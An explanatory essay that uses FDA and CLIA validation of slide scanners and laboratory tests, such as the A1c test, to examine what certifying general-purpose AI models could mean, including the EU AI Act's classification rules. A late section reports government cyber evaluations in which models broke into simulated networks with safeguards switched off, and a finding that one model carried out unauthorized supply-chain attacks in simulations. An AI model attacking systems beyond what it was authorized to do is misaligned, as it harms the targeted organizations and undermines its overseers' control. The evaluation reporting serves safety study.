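# What the validation of slide scanners and laboratory tests teaches about certifying general-purpose AI

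## Medical devices, laboratory tests and general-purpose models

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic products, in many cases before a company may sell them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies the laboratories that test patients' samples. Both federal agencies depend on validation, which means showing with evidence that a method is good enough for its intended use. People who want governments to certify powerful AI systems often cite medicine as the precedent. Each part of the medical system checks something different, and how far the precedent applies to AI depends on what those checks cover.

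### The glass slide and the scanner

A pathologist is a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue and other samples. When a surgeon removes a lump, a technician preserves the tissue in formalin, sets it in paraffin wax, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimeter thick and places it on a glass slide. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so the technician adds dyes, usually hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The pathologist examines the whole slide under a microscope at low magnification, then looks more closely at anything suspicious to judge the shape of the cells and whether they have invaded the surrounding tissue. Doctors usually base treatment on the pathologist's diagnosis. Faison (2012), in *FDA Regulation of Whole Slide Imaging (WSI) Devices*, an FDA presentation to a federal laboratory committee, called this diagnosis the "final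 answer" for most conditions.

In whole slide imaging, a scanner replaces the microscope. Somebody still has to cut and stain the tissue, and a pathologist still has to read it. The scanner moves the slide past a lens and a digital sensor, software assembles the result into one very large image, and the pathologist pans and zooms on a monitor. A fault in the light source, optics, moving stage, sensor, software or display could blur a nucleus or shift a color. The scanner does not interpret the tissue. Separate software analyzes the image, and Faison left it out of the presentation.

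### Devices, kits and laboratory-developed tests

US law treats a product, including software, as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and it is not a drug. Faison illustrated how much the maker's intention matters with a small digital camera that had magnifying lenses. A hobbyist could use it as a camera, but it would become a medical device if its maker intended it for clinical use.

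In vitro diagnostics are devices (reagents, instruments and whole systems) that examine samples taken from the body. A manufacturer of a test kit, for example, designs it, produces it in quantity and sells it to many laboratories with instructions and performance figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025), a single laboratory designs, makes and uses an LDT, often because the disease is a new strain or the science is still changing, as in cancer genomics. The FDA long chose not to enforce its device rules against most LDTs, and its attempt to start doing so ended in March 2025, when a federal court held that LDTs are not devices.

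### The three risk classes

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. A device's class depends on the harm it could do and on its intended use, so the same instrument can fall into different classes if its manufacturer claims different uses for it.

Class I holds the least risky products, such as elastic bandages, manual toothbrushes and ordinary microscopes. Under what the FDA calls general controls, their makers must register their factories, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and label honestly. Makers can sell about 74 percent of Class I devices without first notifying the FDA.

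General controls alone are not enough to ensure that Class II devices, such as the clinical mercury thermometer, are safe and effective, but the FDA knows enough about each type to specify what else is needed. These extra requirements, called special controls, can include performance standards, particular tests before sale, warnings on the label or monitoring after sale. They usually apply to only one type of device.

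Class III, the highest class, is for devices that sustain life, are implanted or could present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* explains that any device of a type that was not on the market before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 also falls into Class III automatically. It is therefore impossible to tell from the class alone whether a product is there because it is dangerous or merely because it is new.

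### The three routes to market

Premarket approval is the normal and most demanding route for Class III devices. The company must give the FDA enough valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Under the regulations, as Faison explains, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if using it will give clinically significant results. The company must show this for the device itself and cannot rely only on its resemblance to one already on sale.

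Most Class II devices and some Class I devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which is named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technology and, where needed, measured performance. Only some 510(k) applications need clinical evidence. A company that cannot find a predicate with the same intended use cannot take this route.

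De Novo classification is for novel devices that were placed in Class III because they had no predicate, although their risks are manageable. Congress created it in 1997. At first a company could request it only after filing a 510(k) and being turned down; since a 2012 amendment, companies can apply directly. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* gives a target of 150 days for a decision, excluding time spent waiting for the company to supply more information. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in Class III and off the market. If it agrees, the device goes into Class I or II, the FDA writes a regulation for the new type, and later companies can use the device as their predicate. The first applicant's evidence therefore shapes the rules for later ones. Slide scanners eventually came to market this way.

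A common blood test for diabetes moved from Class III to Class II in ten weeks. Sugar in the blood sticks to hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The hemoglobin A1c test measures the percentage of hemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. The FDA had kept such tests in Class II since 1980, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes them only as a way to see how well a diagnosed patient's diabetes is controlled and to set the insulin dose. Many doctors were already using them for diagnosis, as the FDA acknowledged in an announcement that Fierce Pharma published as *FDA allows marketing of first A1c test labeled for diagnosing diabetes* (2013). Then the Swiss company Roche asked to sell one for diagnosis. On March 14, 2013, the FDA found no substantial equivalence and put the test in Class III. Roche filed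 a De Novo request on March 29, and the FDA moved the test to Class II on May 23. The dates come from the Federal Register order *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices; Classification of Hemoglobin A1c* (2014).

Roche was measuring the same thing as before but wanted to make a different claim. It named the 2013 test as the predicate for its next version, which had the same intended use, according to a later FDA review. Another A1c test, meant for both monitoring and diagnosis, needed a separate predicate for each use in its FDA review.

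### What CLIA certifies

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) regulate laboratories rather than devices. According to FDA's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)*, a laboratory needs a CLIA certificate before it may accept human samples for testing. CMS issues the certificates, inspects laboratories and monitors their performance on proficiency tests. The FDA rates each test by complexity, and that rating determines which kind of certificate a laboratory needs. In CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023), 80 percent of laboratories held a certificate of waiver, which covers simple tests such as some pregnancy tests and certain glucose checks. The FDA's definition of an LDT, by contrast, is limited to tests used in laboratories that meet the requirements for high-complexity testing.

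CLIA certifies the laboratory, and its inspectors don't approve products such as Roche's A1c test for sale. That is the FDA's role, but FDA clearance doesn't certify that a given hospital runs the test competently. CLIA still applies to individual tests through what it requires the laboratory to do with each one.

### Verification and three kinds of validity

The CLIA regulations, which appear in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, require a hospital laboratory that buys the Roche test to verify its performance before reporting any patient's result. The laboratory must show that in its own hands the test matches the manufacturer's figures for accuracy (closeness to the true value), precision (agreement between repeated measurements) and the range of values it can report. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies the test or invents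 its own has no manufacturer's figures to match, so it must establish them itself, along with how small an amount the test can detect and which other substances interfere with it.

*Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* quotes the standard vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, which defines verification as objective evidence that an item "fulfils specified requirements". Validation is verification in which those requirements are also adequate for the intended use, so it includes a judgment about the requirements that verification can skip. Everyday usage is looser. Pantanowitz (2014), in *Validation of Whole Slide Imaging in Pathology*, points out that vendors, academic researchers and laboratories all "validate" slide scanners but mean different exercises by it. Vendors want permission to sell, researchers want a publishable result, and laboratories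 want a documented basis for their own clinical use.

The evidence for a medical test can be judged in stages that run from the instrument toward the patient. The first stage is analytical validity, which is whether the test measures what it should, accurately and reliably. For example, if a sample's true A1c is 6.5 percent, the instrument should report something close to 6.5. The special controls that the FDA wrote for diagnostic A1c tests deal almost entirely with analytical validity. A company must compare its test with a standardized method on at least 120 blood samples and show a total error of 6 percent or less. It must also measure precision over at least 20 days, at four concentrations, with three production lots and three instruments where applicable, and show little or no interference from common hemoglobin variants, including the one behind sickle cell disease. The error limit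 is less strict than it sounds, because a sample at 6.5 could read anywhere from about 6.1 to 6.9 if the limit is taken as a share of the true value.

That spread matters because doctors use 6.5 percent as the threshold for diagnosing diabetes. Whether that threshold is in the right place is a question of clinical validity, which *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* defines as how robustly and reliably results correlate with the clinical outcome of interest. A test can be analytically perfect and still lack clinical validity. People with hereditary spherocytosis have red blood cells that break down early, so their hemoglobin has less time to collect sugar. The instrument may report their A1c exactly and still mislead doctors about their blood sugar, and the FDA's 2013 announcement warned against using the test to monitor their diabetes.

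Clinical utility is whether using the test leaves patients better off than current practice does. For A1c, this would mean that earlier diagnosis and treatment prevent some of the strokes, heart disease and nerve damage that untreated diabetes causes. Definitions vary, and a training presentation from the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) also counts changes in what doctors do, whether or not health improves. None of the A1c special controls requires evidence that patients fare better.

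*Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics* (Genzen, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains that FDA review of a commercial test covers both analytical and clinical validity, while the CLIA regulations set standards only for analytical validity. Some laboratories must also meet clinical validity requirements set by New York State or by the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories.

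### General-purpose models and what certifying one could mean

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks and was not built for one stated use. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text and often images, and people use it by typing requests. The same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program, translate a letter and explain an A1c result. The most capable are called frontier models. Developers sell access to them, and other firms build products with them.

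"Certifying" such a model could mean certifying any of four things. Suppose a software firm builds a chatbot on a large developer's frontier model, and a hospital offers the chatbot to its patients to explain their laboratory results.

An examiner could certify the model, the trained system that the developer supplies to this firm and to thousands of other customers. The examiner would have to test it without knowing who will use it or for what. Certifying the chatbot is closer to FDA practice, since it is a product with its own instructions, limits and stated purpose. Certifying the developer would mean examining how it tests its models before release, protects them from theft and handles accidents. CLIA is a rough counterpart, because it also certifies an organization. Finally, an examiner could certify the deployment, meaning the chatbot as used in a particular hospital, in the languages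 its patients speak, with or without a nurse reading the answers first. A laboratory does something similar when it verifies a purchased test on its own premises.

Passing one of these assessments does not mean passing the others. A careful company can release a bad model, and a sound product can fail in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the trials. To prevent a similar confusion, the FDA already warns companies in its guidance that registering a factory in no way denotes approval of the factory or its products.

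Medical validation starts from a stated use. The FDA needs one to choose the device's class, look for a predicate device and decide what evidence to require, and metrologists include the intended use in their definition of validation. The chatbot has a stated use but the model underneath it doesn't, so it is unclear what anyone who wants to certify the model should validate it against.

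## How slide scanners came to be classed as moderate risk

### Why scanners started in Class III

The ordinary microscope is a Class I device, and a company can sell one without filing a 510(k). The exemption comes from 21 CFR 864.3600, the federal regulation on microscopes and their accessories (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Provides New Guidance on Whole Slide Imaging Devices*). A slide scanner does much the same job, giving a pathologist a magnified view of stained tissue. But in 2009, and again in 2011, the FDA said publicly that scanners belonged in Class III, which includes life-sustaining devices.

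The account of those two statements comes from an interested party, Esther Abels, in *Whole Slide Imaging Delivers a Revolution in Medicine* (2017). Abels was a regulatory director at Philips, which makes scanners, and chaired the regulatory taskforce of the Digital Pathology Association, whose members include scanner makers and pathologists. According to Abels, the FDA was worried about risks to patients and thought there was too little scientific evidence to rule them out. Companies still had to show that the machines worked reliably and that pathologists diagnosed as well from a screen as from a microscope.

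The FDA was concerned about primary diagnosis, the diagnosis that a pathologist makes from the slides and that other doctors then act on. A device's class depends heavily on how much a single result can affect a patient's care, as with antibody stains, which color the cells that carry a particular protein. Pathologists usually apply several to the same tumor, so an error in one is unlikely to change the diagnosis, and the FDA puts such stains in Class I. A few, such as the stain for the protein Her2, help decide whether a patient gets a particular drug, and those are in Class III (Wharton, Wood and colleagues, 2021, *Tissue Multiplex Analyte Detection in Anatomic Pathology*). A scanner used for primary diagnosis looks more like the Her2 stain, because every diagnosis in the laboratory depends on it. But the glass slide survives the scan, so a pathologist who distrusts the image can put the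 slide under a microscope.

The FDA never turned its two statements into a formal classification. It didn't have to, because scanners were a type of device new since 1976 and so were already in Class III automatically, "regardless of the level of risk posed by the new device", as FDA's *Classification of the Whole Slide Imaging System* (2018) puts it. A device stays in Class III until the agency classifies or reclassifies it. This rule makes the company produce the evidence, so the FDA does not have to prove that a machine is dangerous before anybody has studied it. But it also keeps a harmless new device in the same class as a heart valve until somebody pays for the studies needed to move it to a lower one.

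Scanners were therefore in Class III both because the FDA thought them risky and because they were new. Moving them to a lower class would take a successful first application from a company as well as a change in the agency's view of the risk. Even specialists found the position hard to follow. In February 2015, Gaffney treated scanners as Class I devices under the microscope regulation and wondered why the FDA was writing technical guidance for products exempt from most of its rules.

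### How the FDA changed its position

For years the Digital Pathology Association had told manufacturers to plan for premarket approval. Its taskforce consisted of regulatory experts from member companies and two pathologists, and the association hired Jeffrey Gibbs, a lawyer who specialized in the FDA, to advise it. The taskforce began meeting the FDA in mid-2014 under the agency's pre-submission process, which lets companies discuss an application before making it. Early in 2015 the taskforce submitted papers arguing for Class II, and it later proposed special controls. After several more meetings that year, the FDA said scanners for primary diagnosis were a candidate for De Novo classification.

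On January 14, 2016, the association changed its advice and suggested that manufacturers file De Novo requests. *DPA Recommends Whole Slide Imaging Manufacturers Submit De Novo Applications* (Kaplan, 2016) reproduces the announcement, in which Gibbs cautioned that scanners were still Class III devices and would remain so until the FDA authorized the first one. Gibbs also cautioned that the agency could keep them in Class III if no application gave reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

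Philips filed its request for the IntelliSite Pathology Solution on December 1, 2016. After 132 days, on April 12, 2017, the FDA placed the device in Class II.

Why the agency changed its mind is less certain than when. Abels credits new evidence from the United States and Europe in 2015, regulators' better understanding of how to measure a scanner's performance, and the taskforce's persistence. *Current State of the Regulatory Trajectory for Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (Abels and Pantanowitz, 2017) also gives the taskforce a major role, but Abels co-wrote it, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The FDA's order does not mention the earlier statements. It gives only the statutory reason for Class II, which is that the agency now had enough information to write special controls.

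Scanners were easier to bring to market in Europe. Under the EU directive then in force, a company could apply the CE mark, which permits sale, essentially by declaring that its scanner met the directive's requirements. Philips, Roche, Leica, Hamamatsu and 3DHistech had CE-marked scanners when the FDA had authorized only two platforms, according to the review *Digital Pathology*. The EU has since replaced the directive with a regulation that requires a performance evaluation, including clinical performance, which brings European practice closer to American practice.

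American hospitals could also avoid the FDA's process. In 2021 Wharton and colleagues reported that many of the digital systems used for primary diagnosis in the United States counted as laboratory-developed tests, because each laboratory had assembled its own combination of scanner, software and screen. The FDA's classification governed what a company could sell for primary diagnosis, but it did much less to restrict what a laboratory did with the parts.

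### The order of January 2018

The FDA published its classification order on January 2, 2018, and gave the new type of device its own regulation, 21 CFR 864.3700. The regulation defines a whole slide imaging system as an automated system for creating, viewing and managing digital slides, "intended as an aid to the pathologist". The FDA named two risks specific to such systems: inaccurate or missing results, which might lead to a wrong diagnosis, and late results. The machine never touches the patient, so both risks concern the information that reaches the doctor.

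Against both risks the FDA set the same remedies, which are the general controls that apply to all devices and two special controls. One special control is a list of evidence that every 510(k) application must contain:

- a statement of which kind of tissue specimen the system is for and which components it consists of
- bench tests of the components, from the slide feeder to the display, and of the assembled system
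- measurements of how far results vary between machines, sites and readers
- a clinical study showing that diagnosis from the screen is non-inferior to diagnosis with an optical microscope, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin
- a human factors study, which examines how people use the interface and where they go wrong

The clinical study has to compare rates of major discordance, meaning how often a diagnosis differs from the reference diagnosis in a way that would change the patient's treatment.

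The other special control covers the label, where the manufacturer must summarize the studies and state that a qualified pathologist is responsible for the validity of the interpretation. The manufacturer must also instruct pathologists to examine the glass slide under a conventional microscope if they doubt that they can read the image accurately. The scanner's classification as moderate risk therefore depends partly on pathologists still having a conventional microscope.

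The scanner regulation contains hardly any numbers. Unlike the special controls for A1c tests, it gives no minimum number of cases, no resolution and no non-inferiority margin. A company reading it would know what kinds of studies to run, but not how large they should be or how good the results had to be.

In practice those answers came from Philips, because its IntelliSite was at first the only scanner available as a predicate. The Digital Pathology Association's *WSI Device Clearances After the Philips De Novo Classification* (2017), an industry article the association published but did not endorse, told rival manufacturers to mimic the design of the Philips studies as closely as possible. It called the bar "especially high", since Philips had used about 2,000 cases and 16,000 readings, and warned them not to expect the FDA to lower it soon. The author guessed that the agency would need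 at least two years to become comfortable with the technology.

Later manufacturers did compare their scanners with the microscope. *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, for example, reports that Roche's scanner is comparable to the microscope for primary diagnosis. Genzen and colleagues count nine findings of substantial equivalence for slide scanners in 2024 alone.

One could object that Philips helped to write the requirements it was the first to meet. Abels says that the FDA's special controls were in line with the taskforce's proposal, and by 2017 a Philips employee was leading the taskforce. The objection has some force, because an expensive trial is easier to pay for if the reward is being first to market. But other companies also had experts on the taskforce, and its chair in 2016 came from another firm, Omnyx. The central test also seems fair, because it measures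 whether pathologists do as well with the scanner as with a microscope, which doesn't favor Philips's optics over any other company's.

### Predicates and small differences

To be substantially equivalent under US law, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that the differences leave it as safe and effective as the predicate and do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA has cleared the second scanner, a third company can name that scanner as its predicate, and a fourth can name the third company's scanner, so only the first device in the chain goes through a full classification.

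Some changes are too large for the chain. The 2017 industry article listed several that might force a scanner maker to file a new De Novo request, or even seek premarket approval. They included adding software that analyzed the image to make the primary diagnosis, adding any function that greatly reduced the pathologist's role, adding specimens that the Philips label had excluded, such as frozen tissue, and replacing one of the required studies with a new instrument for measuring image quality. The FDA has since written separate special controls for software that assists pathologists.

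Critics of the 510(k) system worry more about changes small enough to be cleared, because they can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that pathologists using a microscope make five serious errors in every 100 cases, and that each new scanner is allowed to cause up to one more than its predicate. The first scanner could lead to six errors, the second to seven and the tenth to fifteen, three times as many as with a microscope. Every company would still have passed its comparison honestly.

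Defenders can answer that if every improved scanner needed full premarket approval, companies would improve their scanners less often, and laboratories would keep older and perhaps worse machines for longer. The FDA made a similar argument in 2018, when it said that Class II would help patients get beneficial innovations by reducing regulatory burdens. That is a reasonable argument for a lighter route, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

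The scanner regulation limits how far errors can build up along a chain of predicates, at least for diagnosis. Each company's clinical study must compare its scanner with an optical microscope, whichever scanner it names as the predicate. In the invented example, the tenth scanner could then cause no more than six errors per 100 cases, the same limit as the first.

The clinical study provides a fixed standard only for what it measures. Delay is one of the two risks that the FDA named, and companies must report turnaround time, but the regulation sets no limit on it. Ten successive scanners could each be slightly slower than the last without failing a fixed test, though an FDA reviewer might well object at some point.

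### The EU's two ways of sorting AI

The scanner was in Class III because of its intended use and because it was new. Two classification rules in the European Union's AI Act roughly parallel those reasons. One sorts applications by their purpose, and the other covers the largest models before anyone has established what harm they could do.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out the rule for applications. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU laws listed in an annex and needs an outside assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education and vocational training. A provider can avoid the Annex III label by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document the reasoning.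 This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

Legislators amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but kept the basic test. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, opens with the same wording about what a system "is intended to be used" for, and still lists the exemption and the duty to document it. The classification has not yet taken effect. It starts on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

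The Commission was supposed to explain the rule, with examples, by February 2, 2026, but it did not publish *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until May 19. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the draft says that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. A provider must assess that purpose before the system goes on sale, and the system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it yet.

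Under the draft guidelines, human involvement also has no effect on a system's class. A high-risk system needs human oversight to comply with the rules, but it is still high-risk with that oversight in place. The FDA instead wrote the pathologist into the definition of a slide scanner and put the pathologist's responsibility on the label. A machine that read slides by itself would fall outside that definition and could not rely on the scanner's Class II classification. The European approach seems safer for chatbots, because the person meant to check the answers may be in a hurry or may not exist.

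A general-purpose model has no stated use to classify it by, so the Act has a separate rule for such models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a figure kept in the text of July 27, 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

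Compute is an attractive basis for classifying models because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it doesn't depend on the product's stated purpose. The European Commission explains in its published answers on general-purpose models that the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. But the most advanced models keep changing, while the threshold is a fixed number. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with changes such as better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same amount of compute.

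The threshold resembles automatic Class III in being a default for new and poorly understood things, but its effect is much weaker. A company cannot sell a Class III device for its intended use until the FDA approves or reclassifies it, whereas a developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on extra duties but can still release it. The threshold is also coarser, because every model above it gets the same label. The FDA eventually moved scanners out of the default class and wrote tests specifically for them, and Article 51 has no equivalent step for a particular kind of model.

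AI developers also sort their own models by what the models can do in tests. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that early results were too strong to rule out this level. Sorting by capability measures the danger most directly, but it also depends most on the quality of the tests, and here the company that sells the model applies the rule.

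### Whether a new model can be equivalent to the last

AI developers release new versions every few months, so it would be convenient if each version could inherit its predecessor's standing. OpenAI's recent models are a good test of this idea because outside evaluators have tested several of them on the same tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed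 every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

These break-ins were unrealistic. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Those conditions matter a great deal for judging whether a member of the public could use the model to rob a real company, but less for comparing models. Other tests also show a jump at the same place. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives the figures from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber,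 a set of challenges to break into real software and hardware under controlled conditions, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks with several steps.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs (AI Security Institute) | no successes | 11 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy (Irregular) | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
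| FrontierCyber, Elite | none solved | none solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The previous step, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, looks much smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol identified, and that a success with the newer model cost about the same or slightly more. On this evidence, an examiner could reasonably have called GPT-5.6 Sol equivalent to GPT-5.5 in cyber risk, but could not have called GPT-6 Astra equivalent to GPT-5.6 Sol. The compute threshold would not have distinguished the two cases, since all three models are almost certainly above it.

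A predicate could still be useful for AI. A new model could get a light review if it does about what its predecessor did, and a full review if it doesn't. But the scanner study was a non-inferiority study, which protects patients from a machine that is worse than the old one. A scanner that beats the microscope passes easily. With hacking, the worry is that the new model is better than the old one. An examiner would need an upper limit on dangerous abilities as well as a lower limit on useful ones, and the scanner regulation has nothing like the upper limit.

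The tests also can't be too easy or too hard if they are to show a difference between models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on the Zero Energy network, which may mean that they are equally capable or that the network is now too easy to distinguish them. Two models that failed every run would also look equivalent, even if one had come within a step of succeeding. The microscope has been a stable point of comparison throughout the history of slide scanners. By contrast, the institute went from testing on a weakly defended network to seeing its hardest one defeated in about eight months, while the FDA took about eight years to go from its first statement on scanners to a set of special controls.

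Even with good tests, an examiner would have to decide which differences count. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that it behaves more as its developer intends. In September 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In simulated cybersecurity exercises, with the filters designed to block such activity turned off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI was summarizing a broad set of tests and the institute was examining one kind of misconduct. An examiner might approve the model based on OpenAI's summary but would probably reject it based on the institute's.

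A slide scanner's intended use largely settles in advance which differences matter. The machine is for reading surgical pathology slides, so they are the ones that change or delay a diagnosis. The developer of a general-purpose model could give its intended use as "assists users with a wide range of tasks", but that would describe every competing model too and rule nothing out.

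## What an intended-use statement limits

The intended-use statement for the Philips scanner is only six sentences long, but nearly every phrase excludes some use of the machine, and each exclusion left Philips with less to prove. Innolitics, a consulting firm that takes software companies through FDA review, reproduces the statement in *Philips IntelliSite Pathology Solution*, along with the FDA's decision of April 2017.

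### The Philips statement, clause by clause

The intended-use statement calls the system "an aid to the pathologist to review and interpret digital images", so Philips's main test was of pathologists using the scanner. The company did not have to prove that stained tissue is a good guide to disease, because pathologists had accepted that long before slide scanners existed. It also had no diagnostic software to test. According to the FDA's decision, the system includes no automated image analysis that would count as computer-aided detection or diagnosis.

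The statement covers only slides that a pathologist could otherwise read with a conventional light microscope. It excludes sections that are too thick or too badly stained for the microscope, and Philips did not have to show that a scan could make them readable. A technician checks each slide against the laboratory's own standards before loading it. The statement also excludes slides that pathologists view by fluorescence, using dyes that glow under certain wavelengths of light.

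The intended-use statement covers only surgical tissue prepared in the usual way, fixed in formalin and embedded in paraffin, as in every case in Philips's clinical study. Within that limit the statement is broad, because it names no organ or disease.

The statement then lists specimens the system is not for, each of which would have raised its own problems. A technician prepares a frozen section while the patient is still on the operating table, so the surgeon can decide how much to remove. Freezing distorts the cells, and a late answer can do as much harm as a wrong one. Cytology deals with loose cells, such as those from a cervical smear, which can lie at different depths on the glass. A pathologist at a microscope focuses up and down through them, but a basic scan captures only one level. Blood smears and liquid bone marrow often need more magnification than the scanner provides, which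 is equivalent to a 40x objective lens. The intended use still includes solid cores of marrow embedded in paraffin.

The statement also names Philips's scanner, image management software and display as the parts of the system. The decision adds the software versions (1.7.1.1 for the scanner, 2.5.1.1 for image management) and the display's model number. So Philips did not have to show that anybody could diagnose cancer from a laptop or from another company's scans, but it had less freedom to change the parts. The FDA's *Special 510(k)* records that Philips went back to the agency in 2019 over a display panel from a different supplier.

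The intended-use statement ends with a sentence on the pathologist's responsibility, which the FDA now requires on every scanner's label. Because of that sentence, Philips did not have to prove that its scanner detects every bad image it produces.

Groups representing health care providers are now resisting a similar arrangement for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text or images. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument has some merit. A pathologist who doubts a scan can check the original under a microscope in a minute or so, but a doctor who doubts a chatbot's summary of a long medical record has to read the record,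 which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

### How the law infers an intended use

Companies write their own intended-use statements and have an incentive to word them to avoid regulation, but US law lets the FDA consider other evidence. Under 21 CFR 801.4 (*Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR), a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the company or its representatives say, including in advertisements and conversation, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that the company neither labels nor advertises.

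The FDA added the words about design in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), and the law firm King & Spalding shows them as new text in its marked-up copy of the nearly identical rule for drugs. The maker of the digital camera in Faison's example might never mention medicine. But if it included a bracket that fits the eyepiece of a laboratory microscope and marketed the camera only to pathology departments, it would have a hard time persuading the FDA that the camera was intended for hobbyists.

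A product can also acquire a new intended use partway down a supply chain. If a seller intends a product for a different use than its supplier did, the seller must provide labeling for that use. Similarly, a firm that builds a diabetes app on someone else's language model can give the combined product a medical purpose that the model's developer never claimed.

### Why doctors may go outside the label

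A pathologist who uses the Philips scanner to read a frozen section is using it off-label, meaning for a purpose the FDA has not authorized. This is generally legal because the FDA regulates what companies sell and claim, while the states license doctors. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition.

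Defenders of this freedom usually argue that a label records what a company has paid to prove, and companies have little reason to pay for studies of rare diseases or small markets. A doctor with an unusual patient may therefore have no labeled option. But the patient then gets a device with less evidence behind it, perhaps without knowing. Philips's study, for example, doesn't show how well its scanner handles frozen sections, so the laboratory has to test that itself.

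A company's knowledge of how its device is used is evidence of its intent, but the regulation makes an exception for off-label use. The FDA will not conclude that a company intends a new use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers are using an authorized device that way. Without this exception, Philips might acquire a new and unauthorized intended use on the day it learned that a customer was scanning frozen sections. Philips can know about this use, but it would be in trouble with the FDA if it trained its sales staff to recommend it.

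Developers of general chatbots can't easily use this exception. It applies only to devices that the FDA has authorized or has exempted from premarket notification, and only to use by health care providers. A chatbot that answers medical questions from the public usually hasn't gone through any FDA process, and most of the people asking aren't health care providers.

### When the software reads the slide

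Intended-use statements get narrower when software interprets the image itself. In September 2021 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Paige Prostate, a program that looks for cancer in scanned prostate biopsies. The pathologist reads the image first. If the program then finds suspicious tissue, it marks the single point most likely to be cancerous, and the pathologist looks again. The authorized use covers prostate needle biopsies that have been fixed in formalin, embedded in paraffin and stained with hematoxylin and eosin. It also requires a particular Philips scanner and Paige's viewing software, and pathologists may not use the program's output as the primary diagnosis.

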